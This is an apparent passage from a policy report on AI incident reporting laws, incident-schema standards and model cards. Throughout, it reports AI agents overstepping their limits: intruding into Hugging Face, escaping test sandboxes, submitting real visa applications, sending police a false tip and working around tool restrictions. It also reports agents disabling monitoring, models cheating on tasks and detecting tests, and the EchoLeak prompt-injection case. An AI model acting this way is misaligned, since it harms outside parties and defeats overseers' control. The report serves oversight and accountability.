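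The review therefore could not have helped with the Hugging Face incident, because OpenAI was already a frontier developer and redefining that term would not have made the incident reportable. Newsom's spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". The Legislature can amend any part of the law, but the law schedules no review of the definition that determined in July whether the incident was reportable.

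The July 2025 draft let the Attorney General change the definition of "large developer" by regulation, without a new law. The September amendments removed this power and replaced it with recommendations from the Department of Technology, which require action by the Legislature to take effect. Neither version included a procedure for adding new kinds of reportable incident.

There are good reasons to review who is covered. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, criticise New York's law for relying on computing thresholds, which they say cannot account for AI agents. They prefer criteria based on a system's autonomy, its tools and the setting in which people use it. They cite a June 2026 demonstration in which University of Toronto researchers showed that publicly available models on local machines could power a worm (a program that spreads itself between computers)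 that could adapt its strategy as it spread. A real attack of this kind might involve no frontier model, and the original developer might never hear of it. California's review could at least address the size of the models covered. In the Hugging Face case, the law already covered the right company, but it did not cover what the company's agents did.

### Ossification or a narrow choice

The drafting history suggests that SB 53's trigger is narrow because legislators considered a wider one and dropped it to reduce opposition. The trigger had not become hard to change by July 2026. The law had been in force for less than seven months, too short for many people to have come to depend on its current form, and no agency had built up a statistical series that a new definition would disrupt.

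Engineers respond to ossification by regularly using the parts of a standard that might otherwise stop working. This would not have brought the Hugging Face incident within SB 53, because the law's definition leaves out most events that hurt nobody, and only the Legislature can change that definition.

The trigger could still become hard to change later. Developers will write internal procedures around its four clauses, and people will want to keep the yearly summaries consistent. For now, the political conditions for changing it look unusually good. Mission Local reports that OpenAI's leaders, who opposed SB 1047, have publicly called for SB 53 to be stronger.

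Narrow triggers also have an advantage in that people can apply them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes a discouraging comparison with a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents in critical infrastructure. Four years after Congress passed it, there was still no settled definition of the incidents that companies must report. Cal OES, by contrast, could give an answer on Hugging Face within three weeks of OpenAI's disclosure. Many people think the answer was wrong, but they can see which words in the statute led to it.

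### The same facts under other laws

Reporting duties in New York and Illinois begin on 1 January 2027, so neither state's was in force in July 2026. Both states use California's term, "critical safety incident", and Ziosi and colleagues describe both laws as inspired by SB 53. If a similar intrusion happened in 2027, developers could probably make the same arguments about injury, scale and deception, but they would have 72 hours to report instead of 15 days.

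The EU has two separate duties. Article 73 of the AI Act applies only to providers of high-risk systems, so it would not cover a hacking test inside a developer's own laboratory. The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of the following:

- death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights;
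- serious harm to property or the environment.

This definition sets no minimum number of casualties or amount of money, so it covers much smaller harms than SB 53 does. It still requires some harm, so it excludes pure near misses.

Under Article 55, providers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents. The details are in the EU's code of practice, which developers can voluntarily follow to show that they comply, and which OpenAI has signed. The code covers serious cybersecurity breaches involving a model and requires an initial report within five days. Of all these rules, this one most closely matches the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI could still have disputed whether the breach was serious enough, or whether the duty covers models it had not yet released. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from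 the research organisation GovAI, reports that OpenAI did notify EU authorities. This does not prove that it had to, because a company may notify out of caution.

| Rule | In force in July 2026? | Result for the Hugging Face incident |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Yes | Not reportable, according to Cal OES; arguable under the deception clause |
| New York, RAISE Act | No | No duty yet; probably the same arguments from 2027 |
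| Illinois, Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | No | No duty yet; probably the same arguments from 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | No | Outside its scope, which is high-risk systems |
| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the code of practice | Yes | Probably reportable as a serious cybersecurity breach |

The code does better here because it names a type of event, whereas most of SB 53's definition depends on the size of the harm. A cyberattack by a model can be reportable under the code even if it does limited damage. But naming types works only for types that the drafters thought of. The Anthropic model that submitted real visa applications breached no security and caused no obvious harm to property or health, so that incident would probably fall outside both the code and SB 53.

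US federal officials have asked for much broader disclosure. After the visa incident, as Hoefer recounts, a White House task force called the Super Intelligence Force said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. It put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a process for reporting breaches, hacks and other incidents. "Incidents involving their models" would cover both the visa applications and the Hugging Face intrusion. But a task force's demand is much weaker than a statute, and a court would have trouble penalising a company under such a general phrase.

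### Proposals to report near misses

The public learned of the summer's incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, the companies that agents had breached, and voluntary disclosures by developers. GovAI takes this as a sign of important gaps in the existing reporting rules and makes seven proposals:

1. Extend mandatory reporting to near misses.
2. Include incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use.
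3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Require more reliable attribution, meaning ways to tell whose agent did something.
5. Specify which data developers must preserve.
6. Pilot safe harbours, which would give companies some legal protection if they report early and candidly.
7. Require developers to plan how they will fix failures, check that they make the changes, and ensure that the whole industry learns the lessons.

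Most of California's SB 53 already applies during evaluations, so including them would mainly remove the argument over the deception clause.

SB 53's 15-day reporting period starts when the developer discovers an incident, so a developer that cannot recognise its own agents' work has nothing to report, however well the law defines an incident. Attribution can take days. Hugging Face had already stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it with its own testing.

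The case for a safe harbour has become stronger since GovAI published its brief. Boone reports that the Attorney General's lawsuit cites OpenAI's October disclosure about agents that disabled monitoring, which may lead lawyers at other companies to advise against similar disclosures. But protection from lawsuits is hard to defend when an incident has damaged somebody else's business, which may be why GovAI suggested only a pilot.

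#### What counts as a near miss

The Hugging Face intrusion was not a near miss under the definition Wei and Heim use, because it harmed Hugging Face. It was at most a near miss for something much worse.

California could therefore make such incidents reportable in two ways. It could lower the amount of harm required, for instance by restoring the words about damage to money or property. That would probably have covered the Hugging Face incident, but not an agent that escaped from a sandbox and did nothing else. Or it could cover events that might have caused a catastrophe, which would include some harmless escapes but reopen the argument over how likely a disaster has to be. GovAI's proposal is clearly meant to cover both kinds of event, and a statute would probably need separate wording for each.

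#### California's November recommendations

California's government now wants to widen the law. The Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), issued in September, referred to agents that had worked, sometimes together, to defeat companies' security protocols. The order led to a set of recommendations in November. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), these would:

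- expand safety incident reporting;
- have the state set baseline standards for all AI companies;
- require independent testing during training, development and deployment;
- require companies to have verified plans for containing and shutting down their models, and let the state order a shutdown in an emergency;
- let the state cap the use of AI to design its own successors.

None of this is law yet, but Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has pledged to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). The announcement has only a single phrase about expanding incident reporting, so whoever drafts the bill will have to make the difficult choice of how to expand it. Legislators could add near misses, lower the harm threshold or delete the catastrophic-risk condition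 from the deception clause, and each change would make a different set of events reportable.

#### Whether near misses would swamp the agency

The main practical objection to near-miss reporting is that an agency might receive more reports than it can read and overlook the serious ones. This is a stronger objection for AI agents than for most technologies. KQED reported that the Hugging Face campaign involved more than 17,000 automated actions within hours. If every agent or blocked attempt counted separately, one test could produce hundreds or thousands of reports.

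The current numbers are much less alarming if each episode counts once. The Governor of California refers to "dozens of recent incidents" in which models escaped from test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. A small office could read that many reports. The number will probably rise as companies run more agents, so a law would need from the start a rule for grouping related events.

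Agencies also need a way to decide which reports to read first. Ziosi and colleagues list this among the design choices California faces in implementing SB 53. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, emphasises getting actionable information to the right people in time. That standard is sensible for emergencies but suits near misses less well, because a single near miss may call for no action and become useful only after an analyst has seen several like it.

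Developers could report serious events within days and send the rest as periodic totals with short descriptions. California's regular summaries of risk from internal use already provide a channel for these totals. Developers could also report minor events through a voluntary channel. Wei and Heim discuss how safety-critical industries use mandatory thresholds and voluntary channels, and a state could have both. However, voluntary reporting depends on a company's willingness to report, which may be low during a lawsuit.

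A trigger could also require a report, regardless of harm, whenever an agent leaves its test environment, uses an outside system without permission or disables its monitoring. This would cover the Hugging Face intrusion, the visa applications and the agents that suppressed OpenAI's alerts, but not phishing emails or failed escape attempts. But developers decide what their agents have permission to do, so a company that gave its agents very broad permission would have fewer incidents to report than a more careful competitor. The state would probably have to set some of the limits itself.

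## Incident categories that cannot describe new events

A wider reporting trigger would bring in more reports, but sorting them into categories can still discard their most useful facts. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) repeats an example of two crashes involving the same autonomous vehicle, one with unexpected braking and the other with a misidentified stop sign. A taxonomy of harms and broad technical causes could record both only as collisions that injured people, although engineers would have to fix a different fault in each case.

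California's form has almost no categories, which largely avoids this problem but makes its reports hard to count. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), the European standards body ETSI and the AI Incident Database all have more detailed schemas. Researchers have started to list what such schemas leave out for incidents involving AI agents.

### The OECD framework and ISO/IEC 25870

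The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published a common reporting framework for AI incidents in February 2025. It has 29 fields, called "data elements". ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Incident Reporting; Part 2* (2026) reprints the full list.

| Group | Mandatory fields | Optional fields |
|---|---|---|
| Incident metadata | Title; description; how the AI system relates to the incident; submitter; supporting material | Date of first known occurrence; country; name and version of the system; organisation that developed or deployed it |
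| Harm details | Severity; type of harm | Amount of harm; whether the incident involved unintended or wrongful use |
| People and planet | None | Affected groups; effects on human rights; AI principles concerned |
| Economic context | None | Industry; business function; critical infrastructure; breadth of deployment |
| Data and input | None | Link to the training data |
| AI model | None | Link to the model; usage rights; interaction of several AI systems |
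| Task and output | None | Task; maximum level of autonomy |
| Other | None | Action taken; steps to reproduce the incident; additional information |

Only seven fields are mandatory, so a complete report can omit the date and the name of the AI system. Seven fields, including the title and the description, take open text. Five have a checkbox with room for a short explanation, one takes a date, and the other sixteen offer a list of answers. All of these lists except those for countries, industries and AI principles end with "other (specify)", so a reporter can add a new value without anyone's permission.

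An answer under "other" becomes a standard option only if someone notices that several reporters have described the same thing in different words and adds it to the list.

Both mandatory fields that describe the event's effects are about harm, in line with the OECD's definition of an incident. Ezell and colleagues quote that definition as covering events that lead directly or indirectly to harm to people's health, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. An event that could plausibly lead to an incident is a "hazard", and a near miss would normally be classified as one.

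In spring 2025 the OECD asked a joint committee of the standards bodies ISO and IEC to turn its framework into an international standard. The project's editor describes the draft in a set of undated slides (Garris, in *Role of ISO/IEC 25870*). The draft expands the framework's 29 elements to 36, in five groups, the largest of which describes the harm. Its guiding principle is to stay compatible with the OECD framework. It defines an incident as an event that "results or can result in harm", so it counts near misses as incidents, whereas the OECD counts them as hazards. It leaves others to decide who must report, to whom and when. The target date for publication is October 2027.

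### ETSI's machine-readable version

ETSI's specification, published in March 2026, turns the OECD's fields into a record that computers can exchange. It adds a mandatory field for the version number, bringing the total to 30 fields, eight of them mandatory.

The specification contradicts itself about new values. The main text allows free-form answers in the same thirteen lists as the OECD. But an annex, which is also binding, sets out the record in JSON Schema, a language for describing valid records so that software can check them. A JSON Schema field with a fixed list accepts only the values on that list, and the annex never includes the free-form option. If a report named a new type of harm, a database that follows the main text would accept it, but one that follows the annex would reject the whole report.

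Following the annex strictly would also have effects that ETSI is unlikely to have intended. The submitter field would accept "AI system user" but not the user's name, and a reporter could choose only one type of harm, although the main text allows several. The annex also lacks some of the commas and quotation marks that the format requires, so programmers will have to repair it before software can read it, and they may repair the lists differently. Internet protocols became hard to change partly because software rejected data that the standard allowed, and the first programs built from this annex could do the same.

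Some of the OECD's values also changed when they were carried over. The list of severity levels includes "incident" twice and is missing "disaster". The list of tasks no longer includes "content generation", a common use of language models. These look like slips that a new edition could easily correct. Meanwhile, two schemas with a common origin, published about a year apart, already differ in ways that would affect incident counts.

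Adding a standard value permanently also requires a new edition. The version field shows which edition a record follows, so a recipient can tell whether a value is missing because it was unavailable at the time or because the reporter did not choose it.

### The AI Incident Database's taxonomies

The AI Incident Database lets several taxonomies classify the same incident. The AI Incident Database's *List of taxonomies* shows three in use:

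- **CSETv1**, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, classifies harms that matter for public policy. Its fields include the sector in which someone deployed the system and the basis on which harm was distributed.
- **Goals, Methods, and Failures (GMF)** covers the technical and process factors behind an incident. It has fields for the system's known goal, technology and technical failure.
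- **The MIT AI Risk Repository** sorts incidents into 23 risk domains, such as discrimination and misinformation. It also records whether a human or an AI was responsible, whether the outcome was intentional, and whether it came before or after deployment. Each of these three fields has an "other" option.

Contributors apply these taxonomies to incidents in the database, so submitters don't have to fit an incident into any of them. The free text is mostly news coverage, which is where the database gets its incidents, according to Ezell and colleagues.

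The outside group that contributed a taxonomy remains responsible for it and can revise it to add new values. Anyone else can add values by contributing another taxonomy, if it is good and complete enough to be accepted into the database. Contributors could then apply the new taxonomy to old incidents without going back to the people who reported them.

But they can work only with what the original coverage contains. Ezell and colleagues mention a chatbot that made offensive remarks about minority groups. The database lists the cause as "distributional bias", based on a method for classifying technical causes from public information. With more information, an investigator might have found a more precise cause, such as poor instructions to the people who rated the model's answers during training.

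### What the schemas omit about agents

Ezell and colleagues set out to identify the information an investigator needs to explain an incident involving an agent. They borrow from accident investigation in fields such as aviation, which treats an accident as the end of a chain of causes, and they look for three kinds of cause:

- **System factors** come from how the developer built the agent. Examples are its training data, its standing instructions and its scaffolding, the code that connects the model to its tools.
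- **Contextual factors** come from the particular task and surroundings, such as an ambiguous request, a tool that is unavailable or a web page containing malicious instructions.
- **Cognitive errors** are observable failures in noticing, understanding, deciding or acting. Ezell and colleagues use the term for analysis and do not assume that an agent has a human-like mind.

An investigator needs activity logs, system documentation and details of the tools to tell these causes apart. Ezell and colleagues recommend that every report give the exact version of the model and system, basic information about the tools, and any log excerpts that are safe to share. Developers would keep more sensitive material for investigators who ask for it.

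They apply the framework to EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers discovered and Microsoft then fixed. Hidden instructions in an email could make the assistant reveal confidential data. Public information suggested a cause of each kind, but did not show whether the model had mistaken the hidden instructions for a genuine request or had recognised them as malicious and followed them anyway. Training the model to spot such instructions would help in the first case but perhaps not in the second.

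The model's written reasoning might settle the question, but Ezell and colleagues warn that such reasoning does not always match how a model reached its answer. They do not test whether investigators find causes more reliably with the framework than without it.

*Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) gives a more recent list of 17 elements that a report may need. The paper compares agents with other AI systems, drawing on contributions from 23 experts in universities and industry. It concludes that existing reporting methods do not adequately capture incidents that unfold over many steps.

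Three pairs of elements compare what the design allowed with what happened:

- the autonomy an agent could have had and the autonomy it exercised;
- the tools available to it and the tools it used, including what it sent to them and what came back;
- the planned arrangement of agents and the agents that took part.

The OECD framework has one field for autonomy, which records only the maximum level, and no field for tools. It covers the interaction of several AI systems with a checkbox and a short answer, whereas Pustozerova and colleagues would also record the messages between agents and the rules that coordinated them. Their list includes other elements that the OECD framework lacks, such as the limits of trust between parts of the system and the chain of delegation (who passed the task to whom).

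This list is a preliminary proposal based on expert judgement, and Pustozerova and colleagues leave open which elements should be mandatory. They wrote it for security incidents, in which someone attacks an agent. Citing recent incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, they suggest that the description of the agent could also be used when the agent itself causes the incident. The two lists share many elements, including prompts or messages, reasoning and the actual use of tools. This overlap is some evidence that these are the most serious gaps, but it is not independent evidence, because the later paper builds on the earlier one.

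### Coding the visa applications

The visa incident at Anthropic is a useful test of incident categories because the model did something new and caused little obvious harm. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists it only as a type of behaviour, in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. Anthropic did not name the organisations involved and described the real-world impact of all the cases as minimal.

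A State Department official said the model had submitted one application in May and 19 in August through the department's public form, according to *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026). The model had been working on a practice copy of the form, which failed to load. The department processed none of the applications. Anthropic discovered the incidents it disclosed in late September and contacted the department on 8 October.

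The table puts these facts into ETSI's record. The coding is this reference's own illustration, and another coder could reasonably code several rows differently. The table leaves out the version and title, which are easy to fill in, and some optional fields that add little.

| ETSI field | Entry | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Description (mandatory) | Free text | Fits |
| Relation of the system to the incident (mandatory) | Direct cause | Fits |
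| Submitter (mandatory) | AI system developer or provider | Fits |
| Supporting material (mandatory) | Link to Anthropic's account | Fits, but the account does not name the department |
| Severity (mandatory) | Hazard | Forced |
| Type of harm (mandatory) | Public interest | Forced |
| Date first occurred | May 2026 | Loses the August applications and the date of discovery |
| Affected parties | Government | Fits |
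| Business function | Research and development | Forced; "citizen/customer service" describes the department's side equally well |
| Breadth of deployment | Pilot project | Forced, because this was a test |
| Unintended or wrongful use | Unclear | Forced; the outcome was unintended, but no user misused the model |
| Task | Reasoning and planning | Forced; no value covers acting on websites |
| Maximum autonomy | High, probably | Loses the limits that the test was supposed to set |
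| Action taken | Ceasing | Fits |

The two mandatory fields about harm cause the most trouble. "Hazard" suits an event that caused no injury or damage, but it also suggests that nothing happened, although a government website had received 20 applications that nobody should have sent. The submitter also judges the severity, so Anthropic might well choose "hazard", while the White House task force, which called the incidents "unauthorized and fraudulent use of government and other systems", might choose "serious incident".

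The field for type of harm has no value for "none". Under ETSI's main text a reporter could write in "none", but under the annex every near miss needs a type of harm from the list. The reporter could give the harm that might have occurred, but anyone counting the records would then add possible harms to actual ones unless they also checked the severity field. The ISO standard will have to deal with this too if it treats near misses as incidents.

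The completed categories describe an AI system that directly caused a hazard to the public interest and affected a government. The same categories would also fit an automated system that nearly sent out thousands of wrong tax bills. The visa incident is distinguished by what Anthropic told the model to do, the failure of the practice page, the switch to the real form and the number of applications. These facts appear only in the free-text description, so a count of incidents by category would miss them.

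The proposals for agents would separate most of these facts. In Ezell and colleagues' terms, the missing practice page is a contextual factor, because a tool was unavailable. The choice of the real form looks like an error in decision-making. Whatever let a model under test reach a live government website may be a system factor. Pustozerova and colleagues would also record the limits of the test environment and each of the model's exchanges with the website.

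#### The same incident in the MIT taxonomy

The MIT taxonomy in the AI Incident Database has far fewer fields. The coding is again only an illustration.

- **Entity:** AI. This fits, although people set up the test.
- **Intent:** unclear. The model filled in and sent the forms as part of its task, but its developer did not want it to use the real website. A coder has to decide whose intention counts.
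- **Timing:** "other". "Pre-deployment" is tempting because this was a test, but it could suggest that the incident stayed inside the company.
- **Risk domain:** probably one that covers failures of AI systems themselves. This would put the incident alongside many ordinary malfunctions.

This coding loses even more detail than ETSI's, but the coder does not have to invent a harm and can answer "other" for timing. The GMF taxonomy would add a field for the known technical failure, which a coder could leave empty until Anthropic publishes more.

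#### Anthropic's own categories

Anthropic described the incidents without a reporting form and grouped them by what the model had done. Besides submitting sensitive forms, Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, worked around restrictions on data, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on one of its tools. None of these has its own value in the OECD's or ETSI's lists.

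Curi and colleagues report that an Anthropic model also sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. Under these categories, the tip presumably belongs with the visa applications, since in both cases a model sent false information to a real public body. In the OECD framework, the two incidents might share an affected party but differ in type of harm, and no field would link them by behaviour.

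The weakness of a developer's own categories is that the developer chooses the wording. "Submitting a sensitive form" sounds milder than "fraudulent use", and another company might describe the same behaviour differently. These categories are more useful as suggestions for a shared taxonomy than as a substitute for one.

### One global schema or several

With a single global schema, a developer could send the same record to every regulator. Garris says the drafters of ISO/IEC 25870 have compared it with California's SB 53, the EU's AI Act, and reporting systems for medical devices and consumer products. They want the standard to complement such systems by adding a description of the AI system and the harm. Without a common schema, the process the White House is designing may just add another form.

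Even a global schema would need local additions. California requires developers to say whether an incident involved internal use of a model, but none of the OECD's 29 fields directly records this.

ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Incident Reporting; Part 1* (2026) argues for several schemas. It reports that people need fundamentally different information for AI safety than for AI security. It also identifies three groups of users: independent collectors of incident data, governments with their own databases, and companies dealing with weaknesses in their products. ETSI expected requirements to keep changing.

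ETSI therefore specified a very small record that gives the location of a set of incident data or a reporting format, and allowed for many formats. The 30-field record is one of these formats, and a separate format for security is another part of the same series.

Several schemas help only if they record different things. ETSI's record and the draft ISO standard are both based on the OECD's 29 elements, so a gap in the OECD's list, such as the missing field for tools, can easily carry over to both. The taxonomies in the AI Incident Database have separate origins and cover harm, technical failure and risk, so an incident that fits badly into one has a better chance of fitting into another.

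The disadvantage is that someone has to do the extra classifying, and the resulting counts may differ. A count of harms might leave out the visa applications, while a count of AI systems acting against their developers' wishes would include them. People who wanted to show that agents were safe or dangerous could choose the count that suited them.

A single schema seems best for facts that mean the same everywhere, such as dates, the developer's name and the model version. The OECD's framework already covers these, though it should arguably make more of them mandatory. Nobody yet knows which categories of cause and behaviour will be useful for agents, so fixing one global list now would probably produce many more forced entries like those in the visa example. Analysts can instead compare several taxonomies on the same incidents until it becomes clear which distinctions help to prevent further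 incidents.

This approach requires a detailed account of each incident, which can conflict with privacy. Pustozerova and colleagues recommend that standardised reports avoid narrative text and use categories broad enough to contain many reports each, so that nobody can identify a company or extract its secrets from a rare combination of answers. For the visa incident, that would remove the only field where the most useful facts fit. Pustozerova and colleagues also distinguish the evidence a company should log from the part it should disclose, and suggest different levels of detail for the public, for people trying to reproduce an incident and for courts. A regulator could therefore keep the full account and publish only the categories.

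The public databases cannot do this, because they never receive the full account. Anthropic gave less detail about its incidents than it otherwise would have, partly because the affected organisations asked not to be named and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Those are sensible reasons, but volunteers who classify the incidents have little information to work with, whichever taxonomy they use.

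## Model cards and tests that stop being informative

AI developers publish much more about their models, mostly in system cards, than about their incidents. Even a complete and accurate system card can become less useful over time. A field may keep its name and format after its value no longer distinguishes one model from another, or a safe model from a dangerous one.

### From the model card to the system card

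Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, proposed that developers publish a record of one or two pages with every trained model. They presented the idea at a conference in January 2019, when most models did a single job. Their two examples were a program that detects smiles in photographs and one that detects toxic comments. They worried mainly about systems that worked worse for some groups of people, such as commercial face recognition that failed on darker-skinned women. Their card had nine sections:

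1. **Model details**, such as the developer, date, version and licence.
2. **Intended use**, including uses for which the model is unsuitable.
3. **Factors** that may affect performance, such as a person's age or skin type.
4. **Metrics**, meaning how the developer measured performance and why.
5. **Evaluation data** used for the tests.
6. **Training data**, as far as the developer can describe it.
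7. **Quantitative analyses**, with results for each group and for combinations of groups.
8. **Ethical considerations**.
9. **Caveats and recommendations**.

Mitchell and colleagues did not consider the list complete and expected people to adapt it. It has needed a lot of adaptation for general-purpose models. A smile detector has one task, so its developer can report one error rate for each group, but a language model has thousands of tasks. Some of the most important facts about a language model also concern things nobody intends it to do.

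Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, published in May 2025, runs to more than 100 pages. It has chapters on safeguards against misuse, the model's safety as an agent, its alignment (whether it acts as its developer intends), its tendency to cheat on tasks, and its potential to contribute to catastrophes. By the summer of 2026, models' behaviour during tests had itself become a problem. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, written a week after the Hugging Face break-in, quotes a former METR researcher who says models increasingly cheat and detect when someone is evaluating them.

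### Topics that no required field names

The table compares topics like these with the items in California's transparency report and in the *Model Documentation Form*, part of the EU's voluntary code of practice. "Indirect" means that a large developer must cover the topic only if it assessed the topic as a catastrophic risk under its own safety framework.

| Topic | California transparency report | EU form |
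|---|---|---|
| Release date, intended uses, types of output | Named | Named |
| Model size, architecture, training data, computing and energy | No field | Named |
| Involvement of outside evaluators | Named, for large developers | No field |
| Ability to help with biological weapons or hacking | Indirect | No field |
| Deceiving the developer or disabling monitoring | Indirect | No field |
| Cheating on tasks | Indirect at most | No field |
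| Obeying malicious instructions hidden in a web page | Indirect at most | No field |
| Recognising a test | Indirect at most | No field |

The EU form requires precise details about how a developer built the model. Developers give the EU's AI Office the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model) to two significant figures and the training energy in megawatt-hours. The recommended length of written answers ranges from 20 words on the architecture to 400 on the training process. The form has no field for test results or for how the model behaves. The code addresses danger in a separate chapter on safety and security for developers of the most advanced models, as The Decoder explains.

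California does better in the table mainly because the phrase "assessments of catastrophic risks" is so broad. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) also requires a large developer's framework to cover the risk that a model used inside the company gets around oversight. But a developer could reasonably decide that cheating on ordinary programming tasks is not a catastrophic risk and leave it out of the public report, although a customer would want to know about it.

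### How a field goes stale

A developer can fill in a stale field truthfully, and any database will accept the answer, but it no longer helps anyone make a decision. Stale fields are different from missing fields and ossified ones.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* scores AI developers on how much they disclose. Under the index's earlier rules, a developer could earn credit for describing a language model as capable of "text generation" (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), which every language model can do. Model size could become similarly uninformative in the EU form, where customers and national authorities see only a range. The highest range is "more than one trillion parameters", and if most leading models pass that size, the range will no longer distinguish them.

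Test scores tend to become uninformative faster because developers work hard to raise them. A test is **saturated** when the best models score so close to the maximum that it can no longer measure improvement. Readers also use tests of dangerous abilities to rule out danger, usually by checking that the model does worse than human experts. A test can stop being useful for this purpose even while it still ranks models well.

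Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, found an example in Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The report compared the model with earlier Gemini models on six chemical and biological tests, and the new model did somewhat better on each. When Reed and colleagues added the scores of human experts, Gemini was ahead on three tests and plausibly level on the other three. The tests could still rank Gemini models, but they could no longer reassure anyone about the newest one. (On one of the six, a virology test, the experts had taken a harder version, so that comparison flatters the model.)

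The virology test also failed to separate two OpenAI models, although both scored far below the maximum. OpenAI's report on o3 used the easier version, in which the model picks one correct answer from several. Both o3 and its predecessor o1 scored 59%, so a reader could have concluded that o3 was no better at virology. SecureBio, which created the test, later ran the harder version, in which the model has to identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% against 35% for o1. Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier version may have saturated at 59%.

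### FrontierMath Tier 4

FrontierMath is a set of unpublished mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. Its hardest tier, Tier 4, contains research-level problems. Tier 4 went from nearly impossible for AI models to saturated in 14 months.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2025 | The best model scores about 5% |
| Later in 2025 | OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solves 6 of 48 problems, or 13% |
| June 2026 | Epoch AI corrects 12 problems and removes 7 |
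| September 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 97.6% |

The September result comes from *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI. GPT-6 Astra had also solved the one remaining problem that no AI had solved before, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. The revised tier has about 40 problems, so a score of 97.6% means the model missed about one. Even a much better successor could raise the score by only about two points.

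The first and last scores come from different versions of the test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) reports errors in 42% of problems across all tiers. Corrections and removals affected 19 of the original 50 problems in Tier 4. If all 19 errors had caused the grader to reject correct answers, a perfect set of answers would have scored only about 62% on the old version. Accounting for these errors changes the size of the rise but not the conclusion, because a score of 5% meant two or three correct answers, at most about 10% of the 31 sound problems.

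OpenAI's access to some of the problems does not explain the result either. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, OpenAI funded the benchmark and could see 28 of the original 48 problems with their solutions, while Epoch AI held back the other 20. GPT-5 Pro solved eight problems over two runs, including five that Epoch AI had held back. A model that misses only about one problem must have solved nearly all of the held-back problems too.

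In July 2025, a system card field for this score would have been useful to readers, because the score showed that models could rarely do research-level mathematics and left plenty of room to measure progress. By late 2026, the same field could show only that a model was at a level the best models had already reached.

Epoch AI has since helped to build a much harder test. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) uses 68 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. A model must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, with a budget of $300 per problem and no human help. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%), and four other models solved none. A system card field called "score on the hardest mathematics test" would have dropped from 98% to 3% without any change in the model. A test can also be uninformative because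 it is too hard, and this one doesn't distinguish between the four models that scored zero.

### Why worn-out danger tests are hard to replace

Saturation is a bigger problem in cybersecurity, where tests are supposed to help people decide whether a model is safe to release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can exploit software flaws to run its own code. This score shows that the model is at least capable enough to need strong safeguards, but not how far its abilities exceed the test or whether the next model is twice as dangerous.

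OpenAI also recognised that models might have done well partly because they had already seen old software flaws, so it built an internal version of ExploitBench covering flaws from June to August 2026. That version will also become less informative as newer models learn about those flaws.

A replacement test can be expensive. Axios reports that a customer asked the evaluation company EquiStamp for a "hard mode" version of a popular cybersecurity test, in which models would have to find and exploit serious unpublished flaws. EquiStamp's chief executive said that to do this responsibly he would have to buy information about such flaws, at $50,000 to $100,000 each, in a market where the Russian and North Korean governments also bid. Some testers also told Axios that they now get days with a new model before its release, when they used to get weeks. A law that required developers to report their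 score on a particular cybersecurity test might therefore still require it long after the test had stopped being informative, because nobody had paid for a better one.

### Naming a test or naming a question

A model card field that names a specific test stops being informative when the test does. The field could instead state the question the test was meant to answer, such as "What can the model do without human help, and how did the developer establish this?" That question would have made sense for a chatbot in 2023 and still makes sense for a team of agents in 2026, although a good answer would need very different evidence.

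OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, an interactive reasoning test. *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7%* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the same model scored 62.7% under the standard testing software, which treats every company's model alike. Both figures can be correct. A model card field for an ARC-AGI-3 score would accept either, so a reader who compared one company's 99.9% with another's 62.7% might be comparing the testing software rather than the models.

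Most of California's requirements about risk name a question for developers to answer rather than specify a test, so the law will not need an amendment whenever a test saturates. The disadvantage is that the answers are hard to compare. One developer can answer with a virology exam and another with a laboratory trial, and nobody can rank the two results or plot them on the same graph.

A form could combine the two approaches by keeping the question permanent and letting the named test change. The developer would answer with its current best test and the score at which that test would stop being useful. Brundage and colleagues propose something similar for audits, with findings that would expire when their assumptions fail. Readers would lose the long series of scores but would know when to stop relying on a score.

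### A standard for describing tests

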